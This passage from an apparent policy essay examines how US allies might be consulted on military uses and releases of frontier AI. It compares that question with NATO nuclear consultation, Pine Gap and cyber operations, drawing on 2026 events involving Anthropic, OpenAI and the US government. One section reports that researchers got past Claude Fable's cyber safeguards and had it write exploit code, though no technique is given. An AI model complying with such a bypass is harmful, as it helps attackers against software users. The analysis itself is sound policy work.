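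Averages also don't show when decisions cluster. Washington might change access rules many times in the first week of a war, and the queue would then be longest when ministers had the least time for it.

Allies could consider only the most important cases. If they reviewed one access change in twenty, the average number pending would fall from 19 to about one. But someone has to pick those 50 cases out of the 1,000, and the people who know enough to do it work for the American government or the companies. NATO's Athens Guidelines had a similar weakness, because whoever was deciding whether to use nuclear weapons also judged whether there was time to consult.

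### Frontier models in the war with Iran

In the war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026, it is hard to identify a distinct event on which allies could be consulted. According to Gupta, the war is the first in which the American military has used frontier AI systems on such a scale. She gives little detail about what the models did, which is part of the difficulty, because allies cannot ask to be heard about uses they do not know about.

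Suppose American officers used a model first to translate intercepted messages, then to combine them with satellite pictures, and later to suggest an order of attack. An ally might have a strong opinion on the order of attack but none on the translation. Yet the work could pass from one to the other within an afternoon, without any commander sending a request to anybody. The decision to go to war was a clear event, and allies could have asked for a say in it, but their request would have been about the war rather than the AI.

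Two events away from the battlefield were easier to date, and both concerned what the military could do with AI models. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to prevent its model Claude from being used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 2 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put frontier AI on its classified networks. The Anthropic dispute shows that a company and a government can argue about categories of use in advance, without examining each use. Allies could ask to comment at the same stage.

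A contract is therefore a workable trigger for consultation, though it is only loosely tied to when and how models are used. The May agreements came more than two months after the fighting began, and permission to run models on a classified network covers many purposes. An ally consulted about such a contract could object to autonomous weapons in general, but it would not learn whether a model had helped choose a particular target.

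Some countries had a strong claim to be heard. Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and in March Iran named 18 technology companies as legitimate military targets. A country that hosts data centres for American military AI runs a risk comparable to that of the host countries whose views carried "special weight" in NATO, and the risk lasts as long as the data centres are operating.

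### The reply: nuclear weapons are in use every day

A defender of the nuclear model can answer that nuclear weapons are also in constant use, as a threat. They restrained the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War without being fired. Most of NATO's consultation, including the work of the Nuclear Planning Group, concerned that threat, and the procedure for handling an actual request to use the weapons was never used. On this view, the rare decision to fire was never the main purpose of consultation, so allies lose little if AI has no equivalent decision.

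The reply succeeds for the planning group, because ministers can meet twice a year to discuss what AI should do in war without a specific event to prompt them. It is weaker for consultation before a particular decision, which Pearson and the West Germans wanted most.

Even for standing policy, the two cases differ in what allies can check. A threat works only if it is known, so NATO's nuclear posture was partly public, and several allies had the warheads on their own soil. Governments can keep military uses of AI secret without making them less useful. The Nuclear Planning Group's guidelines were also meant for one or two leaders making one decision. Guidelines on AI would have to govern thousands of officers and officials every day, and an ally that had agreed to them would want to know whether people were following them. Two other arrangements, neither about nuclear use, are closer to this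 problem because they deal with activity that never stops.

### Pine Gap: agreeing to purposes

Pine Gap, near Alice Springs in central Australia, is a ground station for American intelligence satellites. The Australian and American governments established it in 1967 and run it jointly. Its staff work around the clock, watching for missile launches and collecting intelligence on terrorism and weapons programmes, so the Australian government could hardly approve each task.

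Australia's early experience was poor. In 1963 Gough Whitlam, then deputy leader of the opposition, said of another American base that there should be "no annihilation without representation", nearly the same slogan Pearson had used about NATO. In 1973, when Whitlam was prime minister, the United States put Pine Gap on nuclear alert during the Arab-Israeli war without telling him, according to Declassified Australia's *The Myth of a ‘Joint’ Pine Gap* (2026). The National Security Archive dates the wider American alert to 25 October 1973. Pearls and Irritations' commentary *Stress testing the US alliance* adds that Whitlam believed for nearly three years that the base was a Pentagon communications site, because the head of his own defence department had not told him that it served a large CIA operation. If so, Australia's own government was responsible for some of what Whitlam did not know.

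Whitlam's Labor Party wanted control over the bases. Bob Hawke, prime minister from 1983, reduced this demand to "concurrence", according to The Strategist's *The US–Australian joint facilities and the invention of General Knowledge*. Under concurrence, Australia approves a facility's broad function rather than its individual tasks. Both main parties have since supported the resulting policy of "full knowledge and concurrence".

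Defence minister Richard Marles (2023) gave parliament the current definitions. "Full knowledge" means that Australia has a full and detailed understanding of any capability or activity on its territory or using its assets. "Concurrence" means that Australia approves the presence of a capability or function in support of goals both countries have agreed on. Marles said that concurrence does not necessarily mean Australia approves each activity or task.

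An earlier defence minister, Christopher Pyne (2019), in *Ministerial Statement*, listed the practical steps:

- The United States consults Australia about any new purpose for an activity, or a significant change to an existing purpose, and advises it of significant changes in the expected outcomes.
- It briefs Australia on the outcomes actually achieved.
- It gives notice of new equipment or major upgrades early enough for Australia to check that they fit the agreed purposes or to ask questions.

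Pyne added that Australia can withdraw its agreement. At one site, the station at North West Cape, the policy also has the force of a treaty. DFAT's *Exchange of letters relating to Harold E. Holt Naval Communications Station* (2010) explains that a 25-year treaty requires US use of the station to follow the policy of full knowledge and concurrence.

These rules limit consultation to a small number of recognisable events within a continuous stream of activity. A new purpose or a new antenna is a reason to consult Canberra, but turning a satellite towards a new target is not. The same approach could work for AI. A list of agreed military purposes, with notice of any addition, would bring the workload close to the one or two pending cases in the table.

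Australia also has staff inside Pine Gap who can watch the work being done. Marles said that half the personnel there are Australian, and since 1988 an Australian has been deputy chief. Declassified Australia, a critic of the base, accepts that Australians lead some shifts, request intelligence and see much of what the base collects. But it disputes that the two countries are equal there, because the chief is always an American, most requests for intelligence come from Washington and American military commands, and many of the Australians work in catering, cleaning, security or maintenance. Using research from 2015 and 2016, it estimates that about 50 of the roughly 180 people in operations and analysis are Australian officials. These estimates are old because the government keeps current staffing secret, but they suggest that Australia has access without control, which is also what the official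 definition provides for.

Declassified Australia also cites a leaked American document that uses the phrase "full knowledge and compliance" where Australian ministers say "concurrence", and infers that Washington expects obedience. One word in an internal paper is weak evidence for that. A more serious problem with concurrence is that nobody outside the two governments can tell whether it has ever changed anything. Neither Marles nor Pyne names an American proposal that Australia refused or altered.

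Ministers have kept this silence even about military strikes. The Australian Department of Defence's *Australia's Unmanned Aerial Systems Policy* (2014) and later briefing papers gave ministers answers for parliament, stating that all activities at Pine Gap were subject to full knowledge and concurrence but that the government did not comment on whether the base helped American drone strikes. When a journalist asked Anthony Albanese whether the United States had used Pine Gap in an attack on Iran, he replied that "we don't talk about intelligence", according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference*.

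The 2026 war made the question more pressing. An American submarine with three Australian sailors aboard sank an Iranian warship in the Indian Ocean, killing at least 87 people. Greene and Curtis reported in *Defence refusing to say whether Harold E Holt naval communication station helped* that security experts thought the North West Cape station had probably supported the operation, and that the Defence Department would not say whether it had. The New Daily reported in *The spy base we’re not supposed to know about is getting bigger* (2026) that in October the government was still declining to say how the United States used intelligence from Pine Gap.

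The war also exposes a gap in consulting by purpose. If a facility's agreed purpose is to support American submarines, using it in a new war does not change that purpose, so the rules give Canberra no new chance to object, though the secret terms may be narrower. The gap would be wider with AI, because "intelligence analysis" or "planning" could describe nearly everything a general-purpose model does for an army. Allies would need to agree on purposes narrow enough to rule out some uses, for example by allowing analysis but not the nomination of people as targets.

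The base also stands on Australian land, an advantage that most allies would lack with AI. An ally whose ministries rely on a model in an American data centre has no site to close and no staff at the site, unless the terms of access provide for them. Using Australia's advantage can still be dangerous. According to The Australian, some members of the Nixon administration seriously considered ending the alliance in mid-1974 in a dispute over the future of the American facilities in Australia.

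### American cyber operations on allied networks

Allies have found it harder to get a say in American activities that have no fixed site. In 2018 Cyber Command, which conducts the American military's operations in computer networks, adopted an approach called "defend forward". Its operators try to disrupt hostile hackers close to the source instead of waiting for them to reach American systems. The command aims to do so "seamlessly, globally, and continuously". Hackers often work through other people's machines, so operators who follow them may end up on a server in an allied country.

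Allied intelligence services had long watched adversaries on each other's networks, or passed through those networks on the way to a target. Max Smeets (2019), in *NATO Allies Need to Come to Terms With Offensive Cyber Operations*, distinguishes both activities from disruption, which means entering a network to break something. He knew of only one public case of disruption on an allied network, in late 2016, when US Cyber Command wiped Islamic State propaganda from a server in Germany.

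American officials had argued about whether to tell the allies. The dispute reached cabinet level and concerned Germany in particular, according to the National Security Archive. The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies* reports that the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Cyber Command feared leaks. The Pentagon listed about three dozen countries, besides Iraq and Syria, that might host Islamic State's servers. It notified about 15 of them and went after targets in five or six (The Washington Times, 2017).

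It is less certain what Germany was told, and when. Smeets (2019), in *Cyber Command's Strategy Risks Friction With Allies*, writes that Washington notified Berlin "in some fashion" without asking for consent. *A Transatlantic Dialogue on Military Cyber Operations*, a workshop report by Chesney, Smeets and Kaminska (2019), says that Berlin had no notice before the operation. These accounts can both be true if Washington notified Berlin during or after the operation. The Germans were angry either way. The memorandum that the two defence ministries had signed in 2008 did not help them, because it covered only the defence of networks and this operation was an attack.

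Under American doctrine, an ally's territory is an unreliable trigger for consultation, because any part of the network that an adversary controls is classed as "red", or hostile. Smeets points out that a machine in the Netherlands under the control of Russian military intelligence would therefore count as red. An American operator would see an operation against that machine as one on hostile territory, even though a Dutch minister would see it as a foreign operation in the Netherlands.

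American officials had meanwhile given up some of their own case-by-case review. Chesney and colleagues describe changes in law and policy that let Cyber Command act against systematic campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran without going to the White House or other departments as often as before. Allies can hardly expect to be consulted on every operation if American departments are not. Their better chance was to influence the standing rules before Washington adopted them, and the same is likely to be true of military AI.

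Smeets proposed that NATO members sign a memorandum on offensive operations in one another's networks. They would agree in advance how to notify each other and how much weight to give factors such as the size and imminence of the threat, the chance of success and the risk to bystanders. He thought a NATO-wide memorandum would stop adversaries from sheltering in the countries most likely to object, but that bilateral agreements would be easier to tailor to each government's needs.

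The allies would first have to agree on what requires permission, and they currently disagree. France and the Netherlands treat sovereignty as a binding rule in cyberspace. HCSS's *NATO allies’ offensive cyber policy* explains that Britain does not consider a remote operation into another state's systems a violation of that state's sovereignty. Under the British view, an unannounced operation may annoy an ally but would not breach its rights.

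A test based on territory also misses some of the harm. In 2014 the security firm Kaspersky reported finding hacking tools from at least five separate groups on a single server in the Middle East. Smeets argues that if one group had tried to disrupt the machine, investigators would probably have arrived sooner and exposed the others' methods. An ally can therefore lose an intelligence source because of an operation in a country that is neither its own nor a friend's. Military AI could do similar damage, for example if an American AI agent used a software flaw that an allied service was secretly relying on.

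Consent has worked better where the United States needed an invitation. In "hunt forward" missions, American teams search a partner's networks for intruders with the partner's knowledge. Some governments still hesitate. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the head of France's cyber command worried in 2023 that such missions exposed the host to American intelligence gathering. Britain has also run such missions, so other allies have a second country to ask.

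Smeets conceded that his memorandum could reduce the allies' concerns but not remove them, since a military might still act without consent. It would also bind only governments, while private companies own most of the networks where the operations take place. He thought the companies should be included in the discussions.

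## Companies, not governments, hold the system

When West Germany asked how NATO might use nuclear weapons on its soil, it was speaking to the government that owned most of them. Private firms built the missiles but had no say over them after delivery.

An AI company usually keeps control of what it builds. It trains the model, runs it on computers it owns or rents, sets the terms of use and decides whether to release it. Most customers send requests to the model and receive answers without holding a copy. A promise by the lead state may therefore not bind the company. A president could promise allies a frontier model in a crisis, and the company could decline to supply it.

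Allies that fear American recklessness want Washington to be able to stop a company, while those that fear abandonment want it to be able to make a company act. The events of 2026 suggest that the American government finds it much easier to stop a company than to make one act.

### Who can decide what

| Who | What they can decide | Where an ally's view could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Training, safeguards, terms of use, customers, model release | Contract talks; testing by an allied government's institute |
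| Board and investors | Who runs the company and how much money it has | Shareholdings of allied funds or firms |
| Cloud provider | Whether to supply computing power and resell the model | Contracts; the law of the country where the data centre stands |
| Commerce Department | Export licences | Requests from diplomats |
| Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Which models qualify for government review before release | Ties between intelligence services |
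| President | Orders to these officials; policy on federal contracts | Direct talks between leaders |
| Congress | The laws under which the others act | Testimony and lobbying |
| Allied regulators | Conditions of sale in their own markets | Directly |

A board's power can be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned days later, after most of the staff threatened to leave. An ally that relied on the board's assurances that week would have been relying on directors, most of whom were about to lose their seats.

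One firm can also fill several of these roles. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power and resells its models. In June 2026, Amazon's researchers wrote the report that led the US government to cut off Anthropic's newest models. Amazon therefore had more influence on that decision than any allied government is known to have had.

The European Union's AI Office can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, as RUSI explains. NATO's members never had this kind of power over American warheads. But European law can only set conditions for a company that wants to sell in Europe. It cannot make the company sell there or make Washington allow the sale.

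### The June directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, which use it to find and fix flaws in software.

Amazon's researchers then found a way of prompting Fable that got past the safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the report, and Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign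 employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's case as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. He said that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused officials' earlier request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single exploit. Anthropic ran those tests itself, though American government researchers agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong.

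Washington froze Anthropic's top models but not OpenAI's, which had shown comparable capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). That is hard to explain if officials were worried about the capabilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that they were punishing Anthropic for an earlier quarrel over military use. An ally trying to predict the next order would need to know which explanation was right.

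Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access returned in stages. On 26 June the US government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable, and on 1 July Fable returned to users worldwide. Although the legal restriction had gone, Washington still had a say in who got Mythos, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when to restore it to other partners, including foreign ones.

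Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised American agencies expanded early access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. The announcement contained no similar promises to allied governments.

The legal basis for the directive is uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time they used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

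Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two main weaknesses in Commerce's letter. First, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality, including citizens of allied countries. Second, under the rules, showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if someone "releases" the technology to that person, and a user who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code.

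Commerce could respond that a rival can copy a model by training another on its answers to an enormous number of questions. But the same rules exempt finished software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The episode showed that a company would obey such an order within hours, but it left open whether a court would uphold one.

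### Voluntary review and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the directive, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed officials to design a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations.

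The US government gets up to 30 days with a model. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this as a period before general release and reports that lobbying had cut it from 90 days. Under the text of the order, the period comes earlier, before the company gives the model to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. The order does not mention allies, so an allied bank or ministry that hoped for early access would have to be chosen as one of these partners. It would get the model after Washington, and only with Washington's agreement.

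The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system by order without authority from Congress.

In practice, companies soon began to wait for permission. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. OpenAI added that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Later that month, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners in their cybersecurity programmes. The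 White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". He argues more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that although no single step amounts to licensing, the steps together do, because every company has seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a left-leaning critic of the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order.

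The licensing description fits what companies did, but an ordinary licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally negotiating early access with OpenAI may therefore not know whether OpenAI is free to agree.

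The framework may also miss some models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. The America First Policy Institute points to a loophole for models that a company does not disclose. That loophole could cover a company's first internal use of a new model, which may matter more to allies than its public launch.

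### Whether Washington consulted any ally

There is no public sign that the United States consulted any ally before imposing or lifting the June controls. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*, from the newsletter Information Matters, states that there was "no notice and no British involvement in either decision".

Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so British officials could contribute first-hand knowledge of the safeguards in dispute. But they had gained that knowledge through their relationship with Anthropic, which gave them no standing with the Commerce Department. That relationship was not secure either, since Anthropic later withheld another model, Mythos 5.1, from British testers before release.

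The European Union had also negotiated with Anthropic, the company that held the model. After weeks of talks, Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, but could not keep that offer because the directive took the access away within days, according to Chatham House.

Going to the White House may have worked no better. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* repeats a Telegraph report that Downing Street spent the weekend after the directive asking for British access. In that report, a single anonymous source close to Trump put the chances at zero. At the G7 summit in Évian a few days later, European leaders met Trump and the heads of several AI companies but did not discuss the directive, according to RUSI.

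Lack of time does not fully explain the silence. If Sacks is right that officials first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, they had at least some time to telephone London. They had two more weeks before deciding to readmit American organisations and leave foreign ones waiting. But although the United States had promised at Athens in 1962 to consult about nuclear weapons, it had made no such promise to anyone about AI models. The episode shows how Washington behaves without a consultation agreement, but it is weaker evidence of how Washington would behave with one.

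### When a company says no

The directive tested whether the government could stop a company. Two other cases concern a company that refused to provide something.

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's forces came to depend on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. That September, Ukraine wanted coverage near Crimea so that it could steer explosive boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Musk refused, saying he feared a major escalation. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch coverage off during the attack, but later corrected this to say that there had been no coverage there and Musk had turned down an emergency request to enable it.

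The United States was arming Ukraine at the time, yet Musk, a businessman, decided whether this operation could use an American network. Ukraine had asked the person with the power to decide, but he had no duty to hear the request and no set procedure for doing so. The case is weaker evidence that a company can defy its own government, because Musk said afterwards that he would have turned the service on if the president had ordered it, and no president had. In 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, which put at least part of the service on terms that the American government had negotiated.

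Anthropic refused its own government in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, which led the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. According to Chatham House, it was the first American company to receive that designation. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and the case was still going on in July.

The government took its business elsewhere instead of forcing Anthropic to change its terms. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract for AI on classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic. The president might have had a stronger tool in the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make companies accept contracts for national defence. Whether he could use it to take control of frontier AI is disputed.

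Then, on 5 June, a presidential memorandum told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. This gives American companies much more reason to refuse when allies ask for such limits. For example, a European government that opposes autonomous weapons might ask an American company to forbid them in its terms of use. If the company agreed to a ban that covered American agencies, it would risk losing its federal contracts.

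Anthropic's refusal also constrained the government less than the public quarrel suggested. According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries while the company and the Pentagon were in court. An ally asking whether the US government could use Anthropic's models would have received different answers from different departments.

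### Whether state power has closed the gap

A defender of the nuclear model can reasonably conclude that private ownership matters less than it seems. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models worldwide within hours of one letter. OpenAI held back a launch at the government's request. When a company refused to serve the military, the military found another supplier and the president changed the rules for the rest. On this view, allies should take their concerns to the president, as they did in the Cold War.

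The argument is strong when an ally wants something stopped. A president who had promised to consult allies before a particular model release could probably delay the release long enough to do so, because companies have shown that they will wait.

Washington is less able to assure an ally of supply. It can promise not to block an ally's access, but a company may still withdraw a model, change its terms or decide that serving a small country is not worth the effort. Promises about use are even harder for Washington to enforce, because companies can watch how customers use their models, while the government would need their records to know whether anyone was breaking a promise to allies. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise remained "concentrated in a handful of companies" (CNAS (2025)). The June directive also began with one company's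 report about another company's product.

The more serious objection is that the state's power is improvised, so allies do not know whom to approach. Commerce sent the letter in June, the national cyber director joined the talks that followed, and the director of the NSA decides which models the government reviews. Anthropic lists four offices or departments that it worked with on the executive order, besides the national security agencies. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the settlement between Anthropic and the administration a "fragile truce". An understanding that an ally reached with one of these offices might not last if another office changed its position.

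NATO's procedure was also loose, but the allies knew that the president would decide and that they could speak in the Council. On AI, they have no agreed forum and can't reliably predict which decisions will reach the president. The condition that a single person decides is therefore partly met when the decision is whether to stop a model, but not when it is whether to supply one.

Congress could supply much of what is missing. Rozenshtein wants a statute with real standards and a defined process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for a legal power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that in July two members of the House, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the government shut models down. The Center for American Progress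 wants any such power to come with disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It does not propose a role for allies, but a law could provide one simply by naming an office to receive their views and requiring notice to them except in an emergency. Allies would also need to include the companies in any discussion of supply or use.

### A single government project

The United States could instead take over the development of AGI. In 2024 a congressional commission on China urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it should exist. She suggests the president might use the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to the project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This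 could have a similar effect to buying the companies, but the government would not have to buy them.

The state would then own the most capable system, as it owns its warheads, so allies would again be consulting the owner. The project could also create occasions for consulting them. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they scale up training by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous capabilities. For urgent warnings she points to CRITIC, a message system set up by the American government in 1959, which in its first year cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Officials could notify allies at the same points as the leadership, if the president agreed.

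Her safeguards would put some limits on that single decider. She wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with binding authority to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what they may do. An ally might then persuade the president and still be refused by the board. That would be worth accepting if the board prevented a disaster, and the ally would at least know who makes the decision.

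Such a project carries larger risks than a complicated chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless project could harm national security more than leaving development to companies. She lists the theft of model weights, military threats from rivals and an "internal power grab" among the emergencies the project would have to plan for. If the project had a monopoly, there would also be no competing company to refuse an improper order or to supply an ally that had fallen out with the project.

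Under a secret national project, allies would lose the access they now have through companies. Britain's institute tested Fable because Anthropic invited it, and the EU could negotiate for access to Mythos without going through the White House first. A government running a secret project would have little reason to allow either. Although British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, Congress passed a law in 1946 that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets.

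## Commercial ties between the lead state and its allies

American companies sell AI models to allied firms, hospitals and ministries. A secret national project would end that access, and the companies would lose those sales. Nuclear warheads held in reserve cost their owner money every year and earn none, so no company loses a sale when a president decides against a strike or spends an afternoon hearing from allies first.

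An AI company earns money from a model only while people use it. Large customers usually pay by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, so a week's delay means a week without that income. Delay also shortens the time a company has the market to itself. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many rivals would have models as capable as its Mythos model within six to 12 months. Giving allies 30 days to comment before a release would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead. Companies sometimes accept such losses. Anthropic kept the first version of Mythos off general sale because it thought the model too dangerous, though it could decide for itself when to end the delay.

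Some allied companies also compete with American ones. Mistral, in Paris, sells models to many of the same customers. If France asked Washington to delay an American model, American officials might wonder whether France was worried about safety or trying to help Mistral. West Germany had no warheads to sell, so its requests about nuclear use could not have raised the same suspicion.

Commercial ties therefore divide allies' requests, give companies a reason to withhold information, and give Washington something to bargain with. The main episodes of 2026 show these effects to different degrees.

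| Episode | Who decided | Who got access | What allies gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of Project Glasswing, April | Anthropic | 11 named American partners and over 40 other organisations | Little; Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model |
| Expansion of Glasswing, June | Anthropic, after talks with the US government | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Compliance with Anthropic's security requirements |
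| "Trusted partners" talks at the G7, June | Nobody; the talks were mainly with the US commerce secretary | No ally at first | No offer reported |
| NATO's Ankara summit, July | No decision on AI access announced | No change announced | Arms deals, with no stated link to AI |
| OpenAI's models for NATO, announced in November | OpenAI and a NATO agency | NATO's core institutions | Their custom; no political concession reported |

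### Allies as customers

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase among the partners at the launch on 7 April. Google, which makes rival models, therefore had Mythos about five months before the EU's cybersecurity agency did. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants in this restricted programme would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced.

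White House officials objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was still talking to the government about bringing others in (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

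European officials also sought access. By 11 May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without obtaining the model (Schaefer, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, 2026). Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, demanded access "on equal terms". Meanwhile, OpenAI offered its own cybersecurity model to the Commission and to European governments and businesses. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse) describes competitors presenting themselves as alternatives while the EU waited. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic told the Commission that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could join Glasswing (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

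All of these were requests for access, and a government asking for a model is in a weak position to object to how the model owner's own government uses it. A European minister might have wanted a say in the NSA's reported use of Mythos against adversaries, particularly if the operations crossed European networks, but insisting on one could have made access harder to get. Cold War allies also wanted incompatible things from Washington, but they were not waiting to receive a product while they argued about its use.

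The allies' interests also differed from one another's. Britain had been testing Mythos since April. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries given access in June. 9to5Mac (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Samsung and NATO were in the same group. A country that already had access had less reason to join a protest by those without it. The French bank BNP Paribas expanded its partnership with Mistral to prepare for the new cyber models, so at least one European company gained business while its neighbours were asking for Mythos.

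In 1968 NATO's members other than the United States could largely agree that they should all be heard. Allies would find it harder to agree on when a model should be released. Hospitals and ministries would want it early, a domestic competitor would want it late, and a cyber agency would want early access for itself but a later release to everyone else.

### Information with a market price

To advise on a model before its release, allies would need to know what it can do, where its safeguards are weak and when the company plans to sell it. The same information would help a competitor. The American defence secretary could show the Nuclear Planning Group what a nuclear strike would do to a German town without helping an allied company win customers. Anthropic would have to be more careful about briefing a French minister, because the French government supports Mistral, a competitor.

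Investors would also pay for such information. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) noted that Anthropic planned to list on the stock market, and the shares began trading in November. An allied official who learned that Washington was about to suspend an Anthropic model could now make money by selling shares before the news became public. Companies and governments can limit this with confidentiality rules and trading bans, but more people know with each government consulted.

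NATO's Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks, buys access to OpenAI's models. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agency's general manager, Dylan Browne, said understanding the models' usage and economics would help it "optimise costs, evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions". Using that knowledge to get a better deal is sensible, but it also gives a supplier a reason to be careful about what it tells the agency.

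There is less evidence that companies have withheld information from allies for commercial reasons. Anthropic cited the risk of misuse when it limited access to Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company refused access for security or commercial reasons, because the same refusal serves both. Companies also disclose a good deal when it suits them. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and by June it had announced that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

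The clearest dispute over disclosure in 2026 was about what the ally would reveal. According to heise online, citing the Financial Times, ENISA and Anthropic discussed how far the company could see into EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source who said the two sides still had to agree on a framework for "secure access". According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company currently keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. A ministry that asks the model to search its networks for weaknesses may therefore leave a list of them with a foreign company. Anthropic is planning a system that would ease this problem by running the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

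Nuclear consultation never required allies to open their files to the lead state's manufacturers. West Germany, for example, could state its views on a proposed strike without giving an American manufacturer such access.

### Access as a bargaining chip

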